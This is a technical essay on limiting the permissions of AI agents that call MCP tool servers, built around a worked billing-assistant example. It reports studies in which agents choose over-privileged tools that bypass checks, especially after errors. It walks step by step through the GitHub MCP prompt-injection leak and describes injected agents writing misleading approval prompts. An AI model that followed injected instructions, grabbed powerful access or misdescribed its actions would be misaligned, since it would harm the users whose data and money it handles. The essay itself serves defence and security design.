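The middle column overstates how often a prompt would fail in ordinary use. Every task was adversarial, and the settings forced the model to call some tool rather than refuse. Two of the models are also small, and none is recent. But an operator can't tell beforehand which figure a new model will resemble, and even the lowest figure means 8 forbidden calls in 200 tasks.

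The zeros result from the design and would hold for any model, because a model can't select a tool that isn't on its list. The proxy checks the tool's name again when the call arrives, since injected text could supply the name of a hidden tool. The billing server needs the same second check for `delete_account`.

These zeros don't account for misuse of permitted tools, so a payments agent that refunded the wrong customer would count as fully compliant. In a further test, Uppala let the models decline to call a tool and gave them 100 requests that their permitted tools could not satisfy. With the forbidden tools hidden, Llama still called a tool in 71% of cases, Qwen in 14% and Haiku in 1%. Uppala also excludes stolen signing keys, malicious tool descriptions and sub-agents with wider permissions than the agent that called them. For the billing assistant, hiding `delete_account` prevents deletions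 but does not make `issue_refund` any harder to misuse.

### Agents that choose more power than they need

Removing a powerful tool is especially worthwhile when a weaker one does the same job. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built 544 scenarios to test which kind an agent chooses when it has both. Each scenario has a task and six tools, any of which can complete it. To change an employee's manager, for example, the agent can use one of three tools that go through the normal personnel system, or one of three that bypass its checks, such as a direct write to the database. The first call to each weaker tool fails with a temporary error, and a second call succeeds.

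Six of the eleven models used a more powerful tool in over 30% of scenarios while an ordinary one remained untried. Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9% of scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 each did so in fewer than 10%. Errors made models much more likely to use a more powerful tool. GPT-5.2 went straight to one in 5 scenarios, switched to one after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and switched after trying two in 35. The deletion at PocketOS also followed an error.

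Ordinary safety training, which teaches agents to refuse harmful requests, did not reliably reduce their unnecessary use of powerful tools. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after this training. It worked as intended on harmful requests, but unnecessary use of powerful tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one model and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other.

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same scenarios on eight models in October 2026. They tested labelling each tool's description with its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10, with and without an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry before moving to a more powerful one. They also counted cases that the original measure leaves out, in which the agent turns to a powerful tool after every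 ordinary one has failed once.

| Model | Used a powerful tool, no guidance | With labels | With labels and instruction | Finished without one, no guidance | With labels and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3% | 76.5% | 57.0% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9% | 71.3% | 51.3% | 3.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% | 9.7% | 2.4% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
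| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 5.9% | 3.3% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

Kimi K2.5 had looked fairly restrained by the original measure, at 18.0%. It usually tried each ordinary tool once and then used a powerful one, although retrying an ordinary tool would have worked. On most of the models, labels alone similarly delayed the use of a powerful tool more than they prevented it. The instruction helped more, probably because it included a direction to retry.

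Two of the smaller models in this study used a powerful tool in 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios when nothing failed, compared with 70.4% and 87.7% when the ordinary tools failed once. Having the tool server handle temporary errors itself may therefore be a simple remedy, though neither study tested it. If the payment processor doesn't respond, for example, the billing server can retry before it reports a failure to the agent. It must send the same reference number each time so that the processor doesn't issue the refund twice.

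Both studies used simulated tools, and newer models will have different rates. Parkinson and colleagues regard labels as an addition to enforcement, not a substitute for it. The surest protection is to leave the powerful tool out, so the billing server should not offer a general `run_query` tool next to `read_invoice`, even if developers find it convenient.

### How a client ends up with every scope

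When a client first contacts the billing server without a token, the server's refusal should list the scopes that the request needs:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer resource_metadata="https://billing.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
                         scope="invoices:read"
```

The client then requests only `invoices:read`. But if the server leaves the scope out, the Model Context Protocol's authorization rules direct the client to request every scope in `scopes_supported`, a list in the server's metadata. If that list is missing too, the client names no scopes and the authorization server decides which scopes to grant.

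This rule exists because MCP clients are general-purpose programs. A client that can connect to any server, whether for billing or weather, has no basis for choosing among scopes it has never encountered. According to the protocol's security guide, if the client requests them all, the authorization server and the user can decide on the right permissions at the consent screen.

That argument fails if the user approves the request without reading it or sees no consent screen, as under enterprise-managed authorization. Unless the authorization server narrows the request, the assistant then holds `refunds:write` while it answers a question about a due date, and instructions injected in a note can cause it to use that permission.

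The Model Context Protocol guide describes other problems with broad tokens. A thief who steals one can use it on unrelated tools. Revoking the token interrupts all of the user's work at once, so people are reluctant to do it. When every call in a log has the same all-purpose scope, it is hard to tell what each call was for. Some users also decline the connection when the consent screen lists too many permissions.

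The server's developers can fix this. `scopes_supported` is supposed to contain only the scopes needed for basic functions, and the guide lists publishing every possible scope there as a common mistake. If the billing server lists only `invoices:read`, a client that requests everything on the list still receives a narrow token. The server can request `refunds:write` when an employee first needs a refund (the next section covers how to grant it for a limited time). Developers should also avoid catch-all scopes such as `full-access`, and should not expand what an existing scope allows without versioning the change, because users agreed to the old meaning.

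### A refund limit

As *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out, a scope covers a type of operation and not its arguments, so the billing server has to check those itself. For a refund of amount a, it could require

a ≤ min(50, c − r) and a + d ≤ 150,

where c is the original charge, r is what the company has already refunded on that charge, and d is the total that the assistant has refunded for this employee today, all in dollars. When Dana asks for the second $40 charge on invoice 2041 to be refunded, c is 40 and r is 0, so the refund goes through. If the model repeats the call, r is now 40 and the server refuses.

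The daily limit is needed because a limit on each refund is easy to get around. An assistant misled by an injected instruction could refund $400 of a large charge in eight refunds of $50. With a daily limit of $150 per employee, the loss could not exceed 60 × $150 = $9,000, even if the same note misled all 60 employees' assistants on one day.

The server must take c and r from the processor's records, not from what the model supplies. It must also check and update the totals in a single step, or two calls that arrive together could both pass the check before either is added to the totals.

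The simplest safeguard for email is to remove the argument that creates the risk. `send_email` can take a customer's ID instead of an address, so that the server looks up the address on file and the model cannot supply another one. This does not stop an attacker who is a customer with a genuine address on file. They could write a note on their own invoice asking the assistant to send them other customers' bills, and each call would pass its own check.

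### The GitHub case

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, May 2025) demonstrated this kind of leak. Invariant Labs, a security company, connected Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application, to a GitHub account through GitHub's official tool server. The account had a public repository with a Pacman game and several private repositories with personal information. The company had set up the account and repositories for the test, so the leak exposed no real user's data.

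The attack needed no access to the account:

1. The attacker filed an issue on the public repository, as anyone on GitHub can. It asked for a section about the project's author, with information from the author's other repositories.
2. The owner asked the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4, to look at the open issues in the public repository.
3. The agent read the attacker's issue and followed it, which brought the contents of private repositories into the model's input.
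4. The agent opened a pull request, a proposed change that anyone can read, on the public repository. It contained the names of private projects, the owner's plan to move to South America and the owner's salary.

Both permissions were legitimate. The owner might well want an agent to read private code, and opening pull requests on a public project is routine. There was no stolen token or malicious tool, and the GitHub server did what the agent requested. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem by changing the server alone. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each call by default, but Invariant Labs observes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

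In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, the programmer Willison attributes the leak to the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them would have prevented it. Invariant Labs proposes a rule limiting an agent to one repository per session. Under that rule, the agent in the demonstration could have read the public issue but not the private repositories. The rule covers only the GitHub tools that it names, so an agent with a separate email tool could still send out whatever it had read. Invariant Labs sells the product that enforces the rule, but a token restricted to the public repository would also have prevented the leak.

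In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its server scans tool calls on public repositories for credentials. This blocks one way for keys to leak, but it wouldn't catch a salary or a travel plan, which doesn't look like a credential. GitLost later exploited the same combination in a different GitHub product.

The billing assistant has all three elements. It can read any customer's invoices, those invoices contain notes that customers wrote, and `send_email` reaches people outside the company. The equivalent of the one-repository rule is a limit of one customer per conversation. Once the assistant has opened Acme's record, any call about another customer fails until Dana starts a new conversation. Since MCP no longer has sessions, the billing server can't identify which calls belong to the same conversation, so the client has to enforce this limit. A less strict approach would track the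 data as it moves from one tool to the next, which requires checks while the agent is running.

Dangerous combinations can also be spread across several agents. If one agent reads invoices and passes summaries to another that sends email, the two together have all three elements, even though neither does alone. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes that companies analyse at the design stage how permissions combine across their agents, so they can find the arrangements that need approval steps or narrower permissions. The list of tasks is a good place to start because it shows which agents pass work to each other.

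### Approving a server's tools and noticing changes

All these limits on permissions depend on the company knowing which tools a server offers, but an MCP server supplies its own list and can add to it later. A company that approved a mail server for searching messages may find a month later that the server also offers a tool to delete them.

Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, describes a way to separate approval of a server from approval of its tools. Metere's employer, Enclawed, sells the software that implements it. The method works as follows:

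1. The server's operator publishes a short signed statement that identifies the server and gives the most sensitive class of data it may handle.
2. Before the first call, the client checks the signature against a fixed set of trusted keys. It also checks that the key's owner may vouch for that class of data, and that the statement is valid for this server's address if it names any.
3. For each server, the company keeps a closed list of permitted tools. The client refuses a call to any other tool before it sends anything over the network, whatever the server advertises.
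4. The client records its decisions in a log that reveals tampering.

Few servers publish such a statement yet. Google's Gmail server doesn't, so Enclawed itself signs a description of that server and permits only tools such as `search_threads` and `create_draft`.

Metere had a language model generate 27,025 different altered tool names, and the software refused every one. This is weak evidence, since any exact-match check would do the same. The test suite was more useful for exposing a flaw in an earlier version, which failed to tie a statement to the server it was issued for.

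The closed list identifies tools by name, so it does not detect changes to a tool that keeps its approved name. A server could keep the name `search_threads` but add an instruction to the tool's description for the model to copy messages elsewhere, or add an argument for personal data. Metere leaves detecting such changes to a separate monitor, which stores each tool's definition when the tool first appears after approval and compares later versions with it.

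If the first version is already malicious, however, the monitor will treat it as normal. A person should therefore read the tool definitions before the company relies on them. The company can then pin each definition by storing a hash of the tool's name, description and arguments when it is approved. Whenever the client fetches the tool list, it recomputes the hashes and withholds any tool whose hash has changed until someone reviews it.

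Pinning creates some work because even a corrected spelling mistake changes the hash. The company runs the billing server itself, so its developers can update the pins as part of each release. An outside server may change its descriptions often, which is a reason to permit few of its tools. Pinning also covers only the tool's definition, so the hash stays the same if the operator changes the code to make `search_threads` keep a copy of every message. The company's only protections against such a change are its judgement of the operator and the limits on what data the tool receives.

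### What narrow limits cost

The first permissions to be removed should be those whose absence creates almost no extra work for employees. Without `delete_account`, for example, employees have to close about six accounts a month in the ordinary billing screen, out of 10,000 requests.

The refund limit involves a real choice. Suppose that the 1,000 monthly refunds are distributed as follows, and that an employee needs three minutes to enter one by hand:

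| Limit per refund | Refunds above the limit | Time to enter them by hand | Most that one injected refund can take |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 300 | 15 hours | $25 |
| $50 | 100 | 5 hours | $50 |
| $100 | 30 | 1.5 hours | $100 |
| $5,000 | 0 | None | $5,000 |

Lowering the limit from $5,000 to $100 adds an hour and a half of work a month and removes nearly all of the possible loss from a single refund. Lowering it to $50 adds another three and a half hours, which is reasonable if injected notes are a serious concern. Lowering it to $25 would add ten more hours to save at most another $25 per refund, which is hard to justify.

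Limiting the tool list has less predictable effects on ordinary work. Uppala also gave the models 140 legitimate requests. Hiding the forbidden tools raised Llama's success rate from 73.6% with an unfiltered list to 82.1%, but lowered Qwen's from 59.3% to 48.6%. The proxy had not refused any permitted calls, so the difference came from how each model handled the shorter list. After shortening a tool list, a company should rerun its own tasks to check whether the agent still completes them.

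Limits on combinations can interfere more with legitimate work. Maloyan and Namiot's agents completed about a third fewer tasks when no data could pass between servers. The one-customer rule interferes less because most support requests concern a single customer, but it will affect an employee who compares two customers' bills.

Agents also differ in how they respond when the permitted tools fail. In tests by Parkinson and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool, but without guidance it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. For refunds, stopping and reporting is the better response, though employees who often see an agent stop may ask for wider permissions.

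Strict limits that prompt users too often can lead them to grant wider access than a slightly looser limit would have. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes users who tire of prompts and choose "Always Allow" for a file search tool because they need it in one project folder. That permission applies whatever the tool's arguments, so the agent can also search the user's home folder without asking. The paper proposes a system, ConLeash, that instead lets users grant limited permissions, such as emailing attachments from one source to one recipient.

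Somebody also has to write the limits and keep them up to date. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) argue in *MiniScope* that writing policies by hand requires security expertise, which many teams lack. Their system works out a small set of permissions for a task and asks the user to approve it. A short file of handwritten rules is manageable for five billing tools but would not be for 500 tools, where automatic proposals that an engineer reviews become more attractive.

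Surapani and colleagues recommend judging least privilege by wrongly refused calls and the burden on users, as well as by the attacks it prevents. The company can measure the first two by reviewing a sample of refused calls each month. If employees later enter most of the refunds refused at the $50 limit by hand, the limit is blocking legitimate work, and the company can weigh the hours spent entering them against the loss that the limit prevents.

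## Granting extra permissions for a limited time

The billing assistant starts with the `invoices:read` scope, so it can explain a bill but can't refund the second charge on invoice 2041. Just-in-time elevation grants `refunds:write` when a refund comes up and removes it afterwards. If the company added the permission to Dana's token permanently, it would sit unused nearly all the time, because the 60 employees who issue refunds request only about 17 a month each.

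### How an administrator gets temporary access

Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview* and Microsoft's *Configure Azure resource role settings in Privileged Identity Management* describe much the same procedure:

1. The company decides in advance who may request which permissions, and the longest time a grant may last. Microsoft allows a limit of 1 to 24 hours.
2. The administrator requests a grant and usually types a reason. Microsoft's customers can also demand a support ticket number, but the software does not check it against any ticketing system.
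3. An approver decides, or the company's settings let the request through without one.
4. The system adds the permissions to the administrator's account.
5. The system removes them when the time runs out, or earlier if the administrator ends the grant.

### The same procedure for an agent

Vendors have started to offer this procedure for agents with few changes. According to Ping Identity's *What is Agent Privilege?* (2026), access requests from agents follow the same approval workflows as requests from people. Google Cloud suggests letting agents elevate themselves when an automated task needs it. Self-elevation helps against a thief who steals a token between tasks, because the token then carries little. It does nothing about an injected note, because a misled agent can elevate itself too. For the billing assistant, every step has to change:

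| Step | Human administrator | Billing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The administrator asks for a role | The billing server refuses a call and names the missing scope, and the client requests it |
| Reason | Free text | Dana's own sentence and the processor's record of the charges |
| Decision | An approver, or automatic | Written policy where records settle the matter, otherwise a person |
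| Issue | A role on the account for some hours | A separate token for one refund |
| Expiry | The end of the time window | After the refund, or within a minute or so if it never happens |

Any call the model writes that exceeds its token's scopes can start a request for more permissions, so the company can't ensure that only trustworthy requests are made. It can, however, limit what a request may obtain. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, call this limit the envelope, meaning the most permissions an agent may hold unless its owner changes the policy. The envelope for Dana's assistant would include refunds, since Dana issues them, but not account deletion.

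A model can always supply a plausible reason, so the decision should rest on evidence that the model did not write. Dana's sentence is good evidence because Dana typed it before the model read any customer's note. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a system can compute an agent's permissions when it assigns the work, because the task arrives as text. The client would have to pass Dana's exact words to whatever makes the decision, since a paraphrase by the model would be no better than a reason the model gives. Even the exact words may be too vague, as with "Sort out the double charges for Acme".

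*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) also uses a stated purpose but relies on it less. The model picks a purpose, such as paying a bill, from a fixed list. The system only prevents a token issued for one purpose from being used for another, and does not assume that the stated purpose is true.

A request can be approved automatically under a policy when records outside the model are enough to check it. For Dana's refund, the policy could require that Dana belongs to the refund group, that Dana's sentence mentions invoice 2041, that the payment processor's records show two equal charges on that invoice, and that the amount is at most $50. If the records show only one charge, the request should go to a person.

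Google and Microsoft disagree on whether a program may act as the approver. Google Cloud suggests having service accounts or agents approve requests by validating tickets, while Microsoft's *Approve activation requests for group members and owners* says that service principals, its accounts for programs, cannot approve requests. What the program checks matters more than whether the approver is a program. If it confirms that a ticket is open, assigned to Dana and linked to invoice 2041, it is applying a policy. A model that reads the ticket and judges the request can be misled by the same text that misleads the agent, and customers write much of the text in support tickets.

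### MCP's step-up flow

MCP has its own procedure for obtaining a missing scope, called step-up authorization. Suppose that Dana asks for the refund while the client's token carries only `invoices:read`. The client sends the call, and the billing server refuses it:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="refunds:write",
                         resource_metadata="https://billing.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
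                         error_description="Refund permission required"
```

Unlike status 401, status 403 here means that the token is valid but lacks a required scope. Under the Model Context Protocol, servers should name every scope the operation needs in one response, so that the client doesn't have to request authorization separately for each.

The client then opens Dana's browser at the authorization server with a new request. It looks roughly like this, with line breaks added and the client ID, return address and PKCE value left out:

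```http
GET /authorize?response_type=code
    &scope=invoices%3Aread%20refunds%3Awrite
    &resource=https%3A%2F%2Fbilling.example HTTP/1.1
```

The authorization server sends back a code, the client exchanges it for a new token, and the client retries the refund:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer NEW-ACCESS-TOKEN
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: issue_refund
```

If the billing server refuses again, the client may retry only a few times before treating the failure as permanent. A client acting for a user should attempt this flow, but one acting on its own behalf, such as a nightly job, may stop immediately.

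The authorization server controls whether Dana sees a prompt. If it has stored an earlier consent, or a policy already allows the scope, the browser may open and close without showing one. A completed step-up therefore doesn't prove that anyone agreed to the refund.

### How permissions accumulate

The 403 response named only `refunds:write`, but the client asked for `invoices:read` as well. Model Context Protocol tells clients to request the union of the scopes they requested before and the scopes the server has just named. If S₀ is the starting set and Cᵢ is the set named in the i-th refusal, then after n step-ups the client requests

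S₀ ∪ C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ.

Nothing in the flow takes a scope away. Suppose the company has since added tools for correcting a customer's address and for crediting an account, and the authorization server grants whatever the client requests:

| Time | Dana's request | Scope named in the refusal | Scopes on the token afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Explain a bill | None | `invoices:read` |
| 9:20 | Send a copy of an invoice | `email:send` | 2 |
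| 10:05 | Refund a double charge | `refunds:write` | 3 |
| 11:30 | Correct an address | `addresses:write` | 4 |
| 14:10 | Credit an account | `credits:write` | 5 |

At 14:30 Dana asks when a bill is due. The assistant needs one scope to answer, but its token carries five while it reads the notes on that invoice. Scopes can be more dangerous together than separately. The company restricted `send_email` to the address on file, but because the token also carries `addresses:write`, an instruction injected into the notes could make the assistant change that address and then send the email.

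A server's refusal covers only the permissions for the current operation, so a client that requested only those would lose permissions it needs for other work. Requesting the union prevents this and saves the server from tracking what each client already holds.

In *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, Soormally describes a test that WunderGraph, Soormally's company, ran on its server before the rule was clear. The test used an example client from MCP's TypeScript software kit, and the client replaced its old scopes instead of adding to them. It could read employee records, but to update one it obtained a token for writing that no longer allowed reading. The next read failed, so the client obtained a token for reading that no longer allowed writing, and the browser kept opening in an endless loop. Soormally asked that the specification require clients to combine their scopes, and the July 2026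 revision does.

Permissions can accumulate further because the flow starts from the scopes a client has *requested*, so its next request may include one that the authorization server refused. The Model Context Protocol's security guide also recommends that servers name related scopes that commonly work together. This saves Dana some interruptions, but it gives the token permissions for work that Dana may never request.

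### Making the extra permission expire

Model Context Protocol recommends the union but lets clients handle a missing scope in other appropriate ways. A client can keep its ordinary token and obtain a second, short-lived one that carries only `refunds:write`. It uses the second token for the refund, then discards it. The ordinary token doesn't change, so the client doesn't need the union to keep its existing permissions.

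A separate token can also be much more specific than a scope. An individual draft submitted to the IETF, the body that standardises OAuth, proposes a transaction token that specifies one tool, one target and a digest of the arguments. The billing server could compare all three with the call it receives. An ordinary `refunds:write` token lacks these details, so the server would have to store the limits itself.

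The company should not issue a refresh token with the elevated token. Under OAuth, a client can request fewer scopes when it refreshes, but the refresh token keeps the full set, so the client can request all of them next time. The extra permission then lasts as long as the refresh token, even if each access token expires quickly.

The alternative is to return to the starting permissions at the end of each task. Parkinson and colleagues' elastic proposal grants each extra permission as a lease, with illustrative limits of 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. Holding a permission also uses up a budget that refills over time. The permission ends when the lease expires, the agent gives it back or the budget runs out. In their worked example, a coding assistant asked to fix a failing build requests read access first and write access only once it knows the cause. It holds write access for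 6 minutes, instead of the 20 it would have held if it had requested it at the start. The example is a simulation with settings chosen to illustrate the idea, and whether models would respond to such a budget is an open question.

The client has to decide when a task is over, for example when Dana starts a new conversation. It can also let the model end a grant early, because the only consequence of a mistake is another permission request, but it should not let the model extend a grant.

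Taking back a permission does not remove what the agent has already read. If the assistant gets access to Acme's payment history for ten minutes, that history stays in the model's input after the access ends. Parkinson and colleagues therefore mark a session once it has read private data, and keep it marked until someone discards its context. In their example, a prompt-injected agent tries to publish private code after its read permissions have ended, and the system still blocks it.

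### Why a time limit is weak

Time limits work well for people because people act slowly. An employee who issues one refund every 30 seconds can issue 120 during an hour's permission, while an agent that makes five calls a second can issue 18,000. To limit the agent to 120 refunds, the company would have to shorten the permission to 24 seconds, which might not be long enough for one slow response from the payment processor.

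Limits on the work itself hold at any speed. Suppose that the $50 limit on each refund applies, but not the $150 daily limit:

| Limit on the grant | Example | Most an injected instruction could refund |
|---|---|---|
| Time | One hour | $900,000 |
| Count | Five refunds | $250 |
| Amount | $80 in total | $80, on any invoices |
| Named object | Invoice 2041 | $80, because it has two $40 charges |
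| Exact action, once | One $40 refund on invoice 2041 | $40, which is the refund Dana requested |

The best limit depends on the tool. A limit on the number of calls works for sending emails, which have no amount to add up. It works badly for reading, because one call may return a thousand records, so it is better to name the customer or invoice. An exact single-use grant is best for actions that nobody can undo. It would be tedious for a task of 40 small steps, which could share one grant that lists the permitted objects and caps the total. A time limit is useful alongside any of these because it removes grants that nobody used.

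Limiting both how long a permission lasts and how many calls it covers can still let the wrong calls through. In a controlled test by Suresh and Gao, a system that limited only a token's lifetime and number of calls allowed eight calls before reaching its call limit. Their system blocked all three malicious calls and completed the legitimate work. Its permission for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call, but the system also checks that a trusted source, such as the user's request, supports the recipient.

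AgentCap reduced the share of prompt injection attacks that succeeded on the AgentDojo benchmark from 33.2% to zero against GPT-5.4, and from 45.6% to 5.1% against GPT-4o. It also lowered the share of tasks the agents completed when not under attack, by 7.2 and 3.1 percentage points respectively. These figures are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the short-lived, single-use grants contributed. Suresh and Gao have not yet tested AgentCap against attackers who adapt to it.

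### When a single-use grant gets issued twice

A single-use token can still lead to two refunds. Suppose the processor returns Dana's $40 but its confirmation gets lost. The agent gets an error and requests the refund again. If the issuer has recorded only that the first token is spent, it may issue a second token for the same refund.

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, measured how often agents propose a call again after an uncertain result. They gave three families of models 282 high-risk actions, each with four kinds of uncertain result, and repeated every combination three times. In 39.8% of the 10,152 runs, the agent proposed an equivalent call again. The rate was 58% after a lost confirmation, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent. Payment systems do time out, but every run in the study included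 an uncertain result, so the rate in ordinary work would be much lower.

An issuer that tracked only spent tokens supplied a fresh one for every repeated request. SUDP, the protocol that ties the use of a secret to one operation that a person approved, also allowed a fresh grant under the same approval. Xu and colleagues' remedy is a lasting record of the approval itself. For Dana's refund, it would work like this:

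1. The billing server records Dana's confirmation, the exact refund and the number of permitted uses, which is one. A repeated request finds this record instead of creating another.
2. Before the server calls the processor, it marks the use as taken and assigns it a reference number. It does this in a single step, so two simultaneous calls can't both succeed.
3. The server sends the refund to the processor with the reference number.
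4. When a receipt arrives, the server marks the refund as complete. If none arrives, it retries with the same reference number, so the processor doesn't pay twice.

This blocked every duplicate in the tests, including 12,000 runs in which Xu and colleagues killed and restarted the process. An ordinary server-side ledger with the same records worked equally well, so keeping the records matters more than adopting a new kind of token. A company also needs a processor that honours reference numbers, because without one a crash at the wrong moment can still produce two payments.

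*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) applies similar limits to purchases by agents. The payment token for a shopping cart works once, within 300 seconds, and only at the payment provider that settles that cart. If the agent retries, the system returns the stored result of the first attempt.

The billing server already checks refunds against the original charge, which catches a repeated full refund once the processor's records show the first. But a $10 goodwill refund on a $40 charge could still go through four times, and the check doesn't catch repeated emails. The lasting record covers these cases, provided that the server recognises two differently worded calls as the same action.

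### Signs that elevation is failing

A loop of repeated requests has several possible causes, including a client that drops its old scopes, a permission that policy will never grant, and an injected instruction that keeps trying. Model Context Protocol's security guide advises clients to remember recent refusals, and servers to log each elevation with the scopes requested and granted. Parkinson and colleagues would make repetition expensive. They multiply the cost of a new grant by

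h = 1 + 0.25 × Σ 2^(−m/30),

where the sum covers all earlier requests and m is the number of minutes since each. Ten requests in quick succession raise the next one's cost to about 3.5 times the normal level, and an hour later the factor has fallen to about 1.6. An injected agent could still use up the budget on purpose and block legitimate work.

Some clients have the opposite problem and can't step up at all. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (gurudatta-stripe, 2026), a Cursor user reports having to log out and consent from the beginning to gain a scope. Someone replying in the thread had trouble finding any MCP server that used scopes in this way. The thread is from February and Cursor may have changed since, but a company should test its own clients, because employees who have to log out for every refund will ask for permanent permission.

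Temporary grants can also become permanent without any such request. A refresh token may extend one past its intended end, and Microsoft has a setting that lets administrators assign active roles with no end date. The company can look for tokens that still carry `refunds:write` the day after a refund. If an employee needs the same extra permission for most tasks, it may belong in the starting set, but the owner should decide that deliberately, because frequent use doesn't show that a permission is safe to hold all day.

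Access may continue briefly after a temporary grant expires. Google Cloud's *Request temporary elevated access with Privileged Access Manager* notes that removing a role takes time to spread through the system. An agent making five calls a second could make 300 more calls for each minute of delay.

A short grant can expire before a long task finishes. If a nightly job has to flag 400 invoices for review and spends four seconds on each, a 20-minute grant lets it flag 300 before the rest fail. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, says the revision's guidance on refresh tokens and preserved scopes exists because such long-running work needs it. Both let the job continue, but they also keep every extra permission active. A grant that lists the 400 invoices, allows one flag on each and expires in the morning would let the job finish without permitting anything else. If the job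 does need a renewal, the issuer should check that the work is still wanted and cover only the remaining invoices. The agent should save its progress and stop until the renewal is granted.

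## Asking a person to approve a call

A single-use grant for a $40 refund on invoice 2041 doesn't show whether Dana wanted the refund. An approval step holds the call until someone outside the model agrees to it. Dana knows whether they asked for the refund, so their approval can supply the evidence of intent that the model's request lacks.

A click on "Approve" is good evidence only under certain conditions. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, set two: a compromised agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must commit to exactly the action that runs. They take the second from European payment rules, under which a payer's code works only for the amount and payee that the payer saw. A human approver also needs the time, knowledge and authority to refuse. (Dana's consent to the billing server's first connection doesn't count, because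 it named no refund.)

### What the approver sees

Many agents write the text of their own approval prompts, so a person can approve a description that doesn't match what the command does. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) studies this mismatch in coding agents. A misled agent can describe a harmful command as a change to editor settings, or add so much harmless text that the harmful part scrolls out of view.

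Weng's remedy is a mediator, a program outside the agent that every action has to pass through:

1. The mediator intercepts the command that the agent actually issued.
2. It removes padding, decodes disguised text and reads any script that the command would run. From these it lists the facts that matter for security, such as files the command would destroy or addresses it would contact.
3. It shows the person those facts and labels the agent's description as untrusted. If it cannot work out what a command does, it marks the command "uninspectable".
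4. It stores a hash of the approved action and refuses to run any other action under that approval.

Weng tested a prototype on two public collections of commands. Of 1,330 known ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs, it let 10.0% through without a warning, all of which used programs on its list of trusted tools. Of 28,798 examples of normal use, it marked 87.0% uninspectable, mostly because the tool was missing from that list. A longer list would mean fewer prompts but more missed abuse, and Weng concludes that a mediator that only examines commands cannot avoid this trade-off. The prototype refused all three attempts to swap an action after approval, which any hash comparison should do. The tests did not involve people or commercial agents. The prototype assumes, but does not enforce, that agents cannot bypass the mediator or answer its prompts.

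Tool servers make the display problem easier. A shell command can do almost anything, but `issue_refund` takes only an invoice number and an amount, so there is little to decode. Model Context Protocol already recommends that clients show users a tool's inputs before they send the call. Those inputs may still tell Dana too little, since "$40 on invoice 2041" doesn't include the customer's name or the number of charges. The billing server can look these up and return a record for the client to display. An example in a lecture from UT Austin lists targets, values, timing and preconditions, and a billing version might look like this:

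```json
{
  "operation": "issue_refund",
  "invoice_id": "2041",
  "customer": "Acme",
  "amount": 40,
  "approve_before": "2026-12-07T10:15:00Z",
  "preconditions": {"charges": [40, 40], "already_refunded": 0}
}
```

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much the display of an approval prompt matters. They divided 80 volunteers among four kinds of prompt, and each volunteer judged six harmful and six harmless requests. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so the violation shows only in the file's history.

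| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Arguments, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The last step, which only reorganised them, may have made no difference to harmful approvals, because the 95% interval for the adjusted effect runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the harmful requests. Half of all requests in the test were harmful, but harmful requests are rare in ordinary work, so reviewers would probably be less alert there.

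Automated approvers also depend on what they are shown. Kodathala and colleagues had 15 language models judge an email that the agent had copied to an extra recipient. All 15 approved it when they saw the agent's description, which left out the extra recipient, and all 15 refused it when trusted code listed both recipients. Across all the attacks in that test, the trusted display raised the share the models caught from 30% to 98%. It also led them to refuse 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, though a flaw in the test material caused most of those refusals.

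### The call that runs must be the call approved

An approval that names only a tool or a session lets the agent change the arguments afterwards. The billing server should therefore store a hash of the approved record and compare it with the call it is about to carry out. Some products let the approver edit a request as well as accept or reject it, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). If Dana corrects $80 to $40, the server must hash the corrected version.

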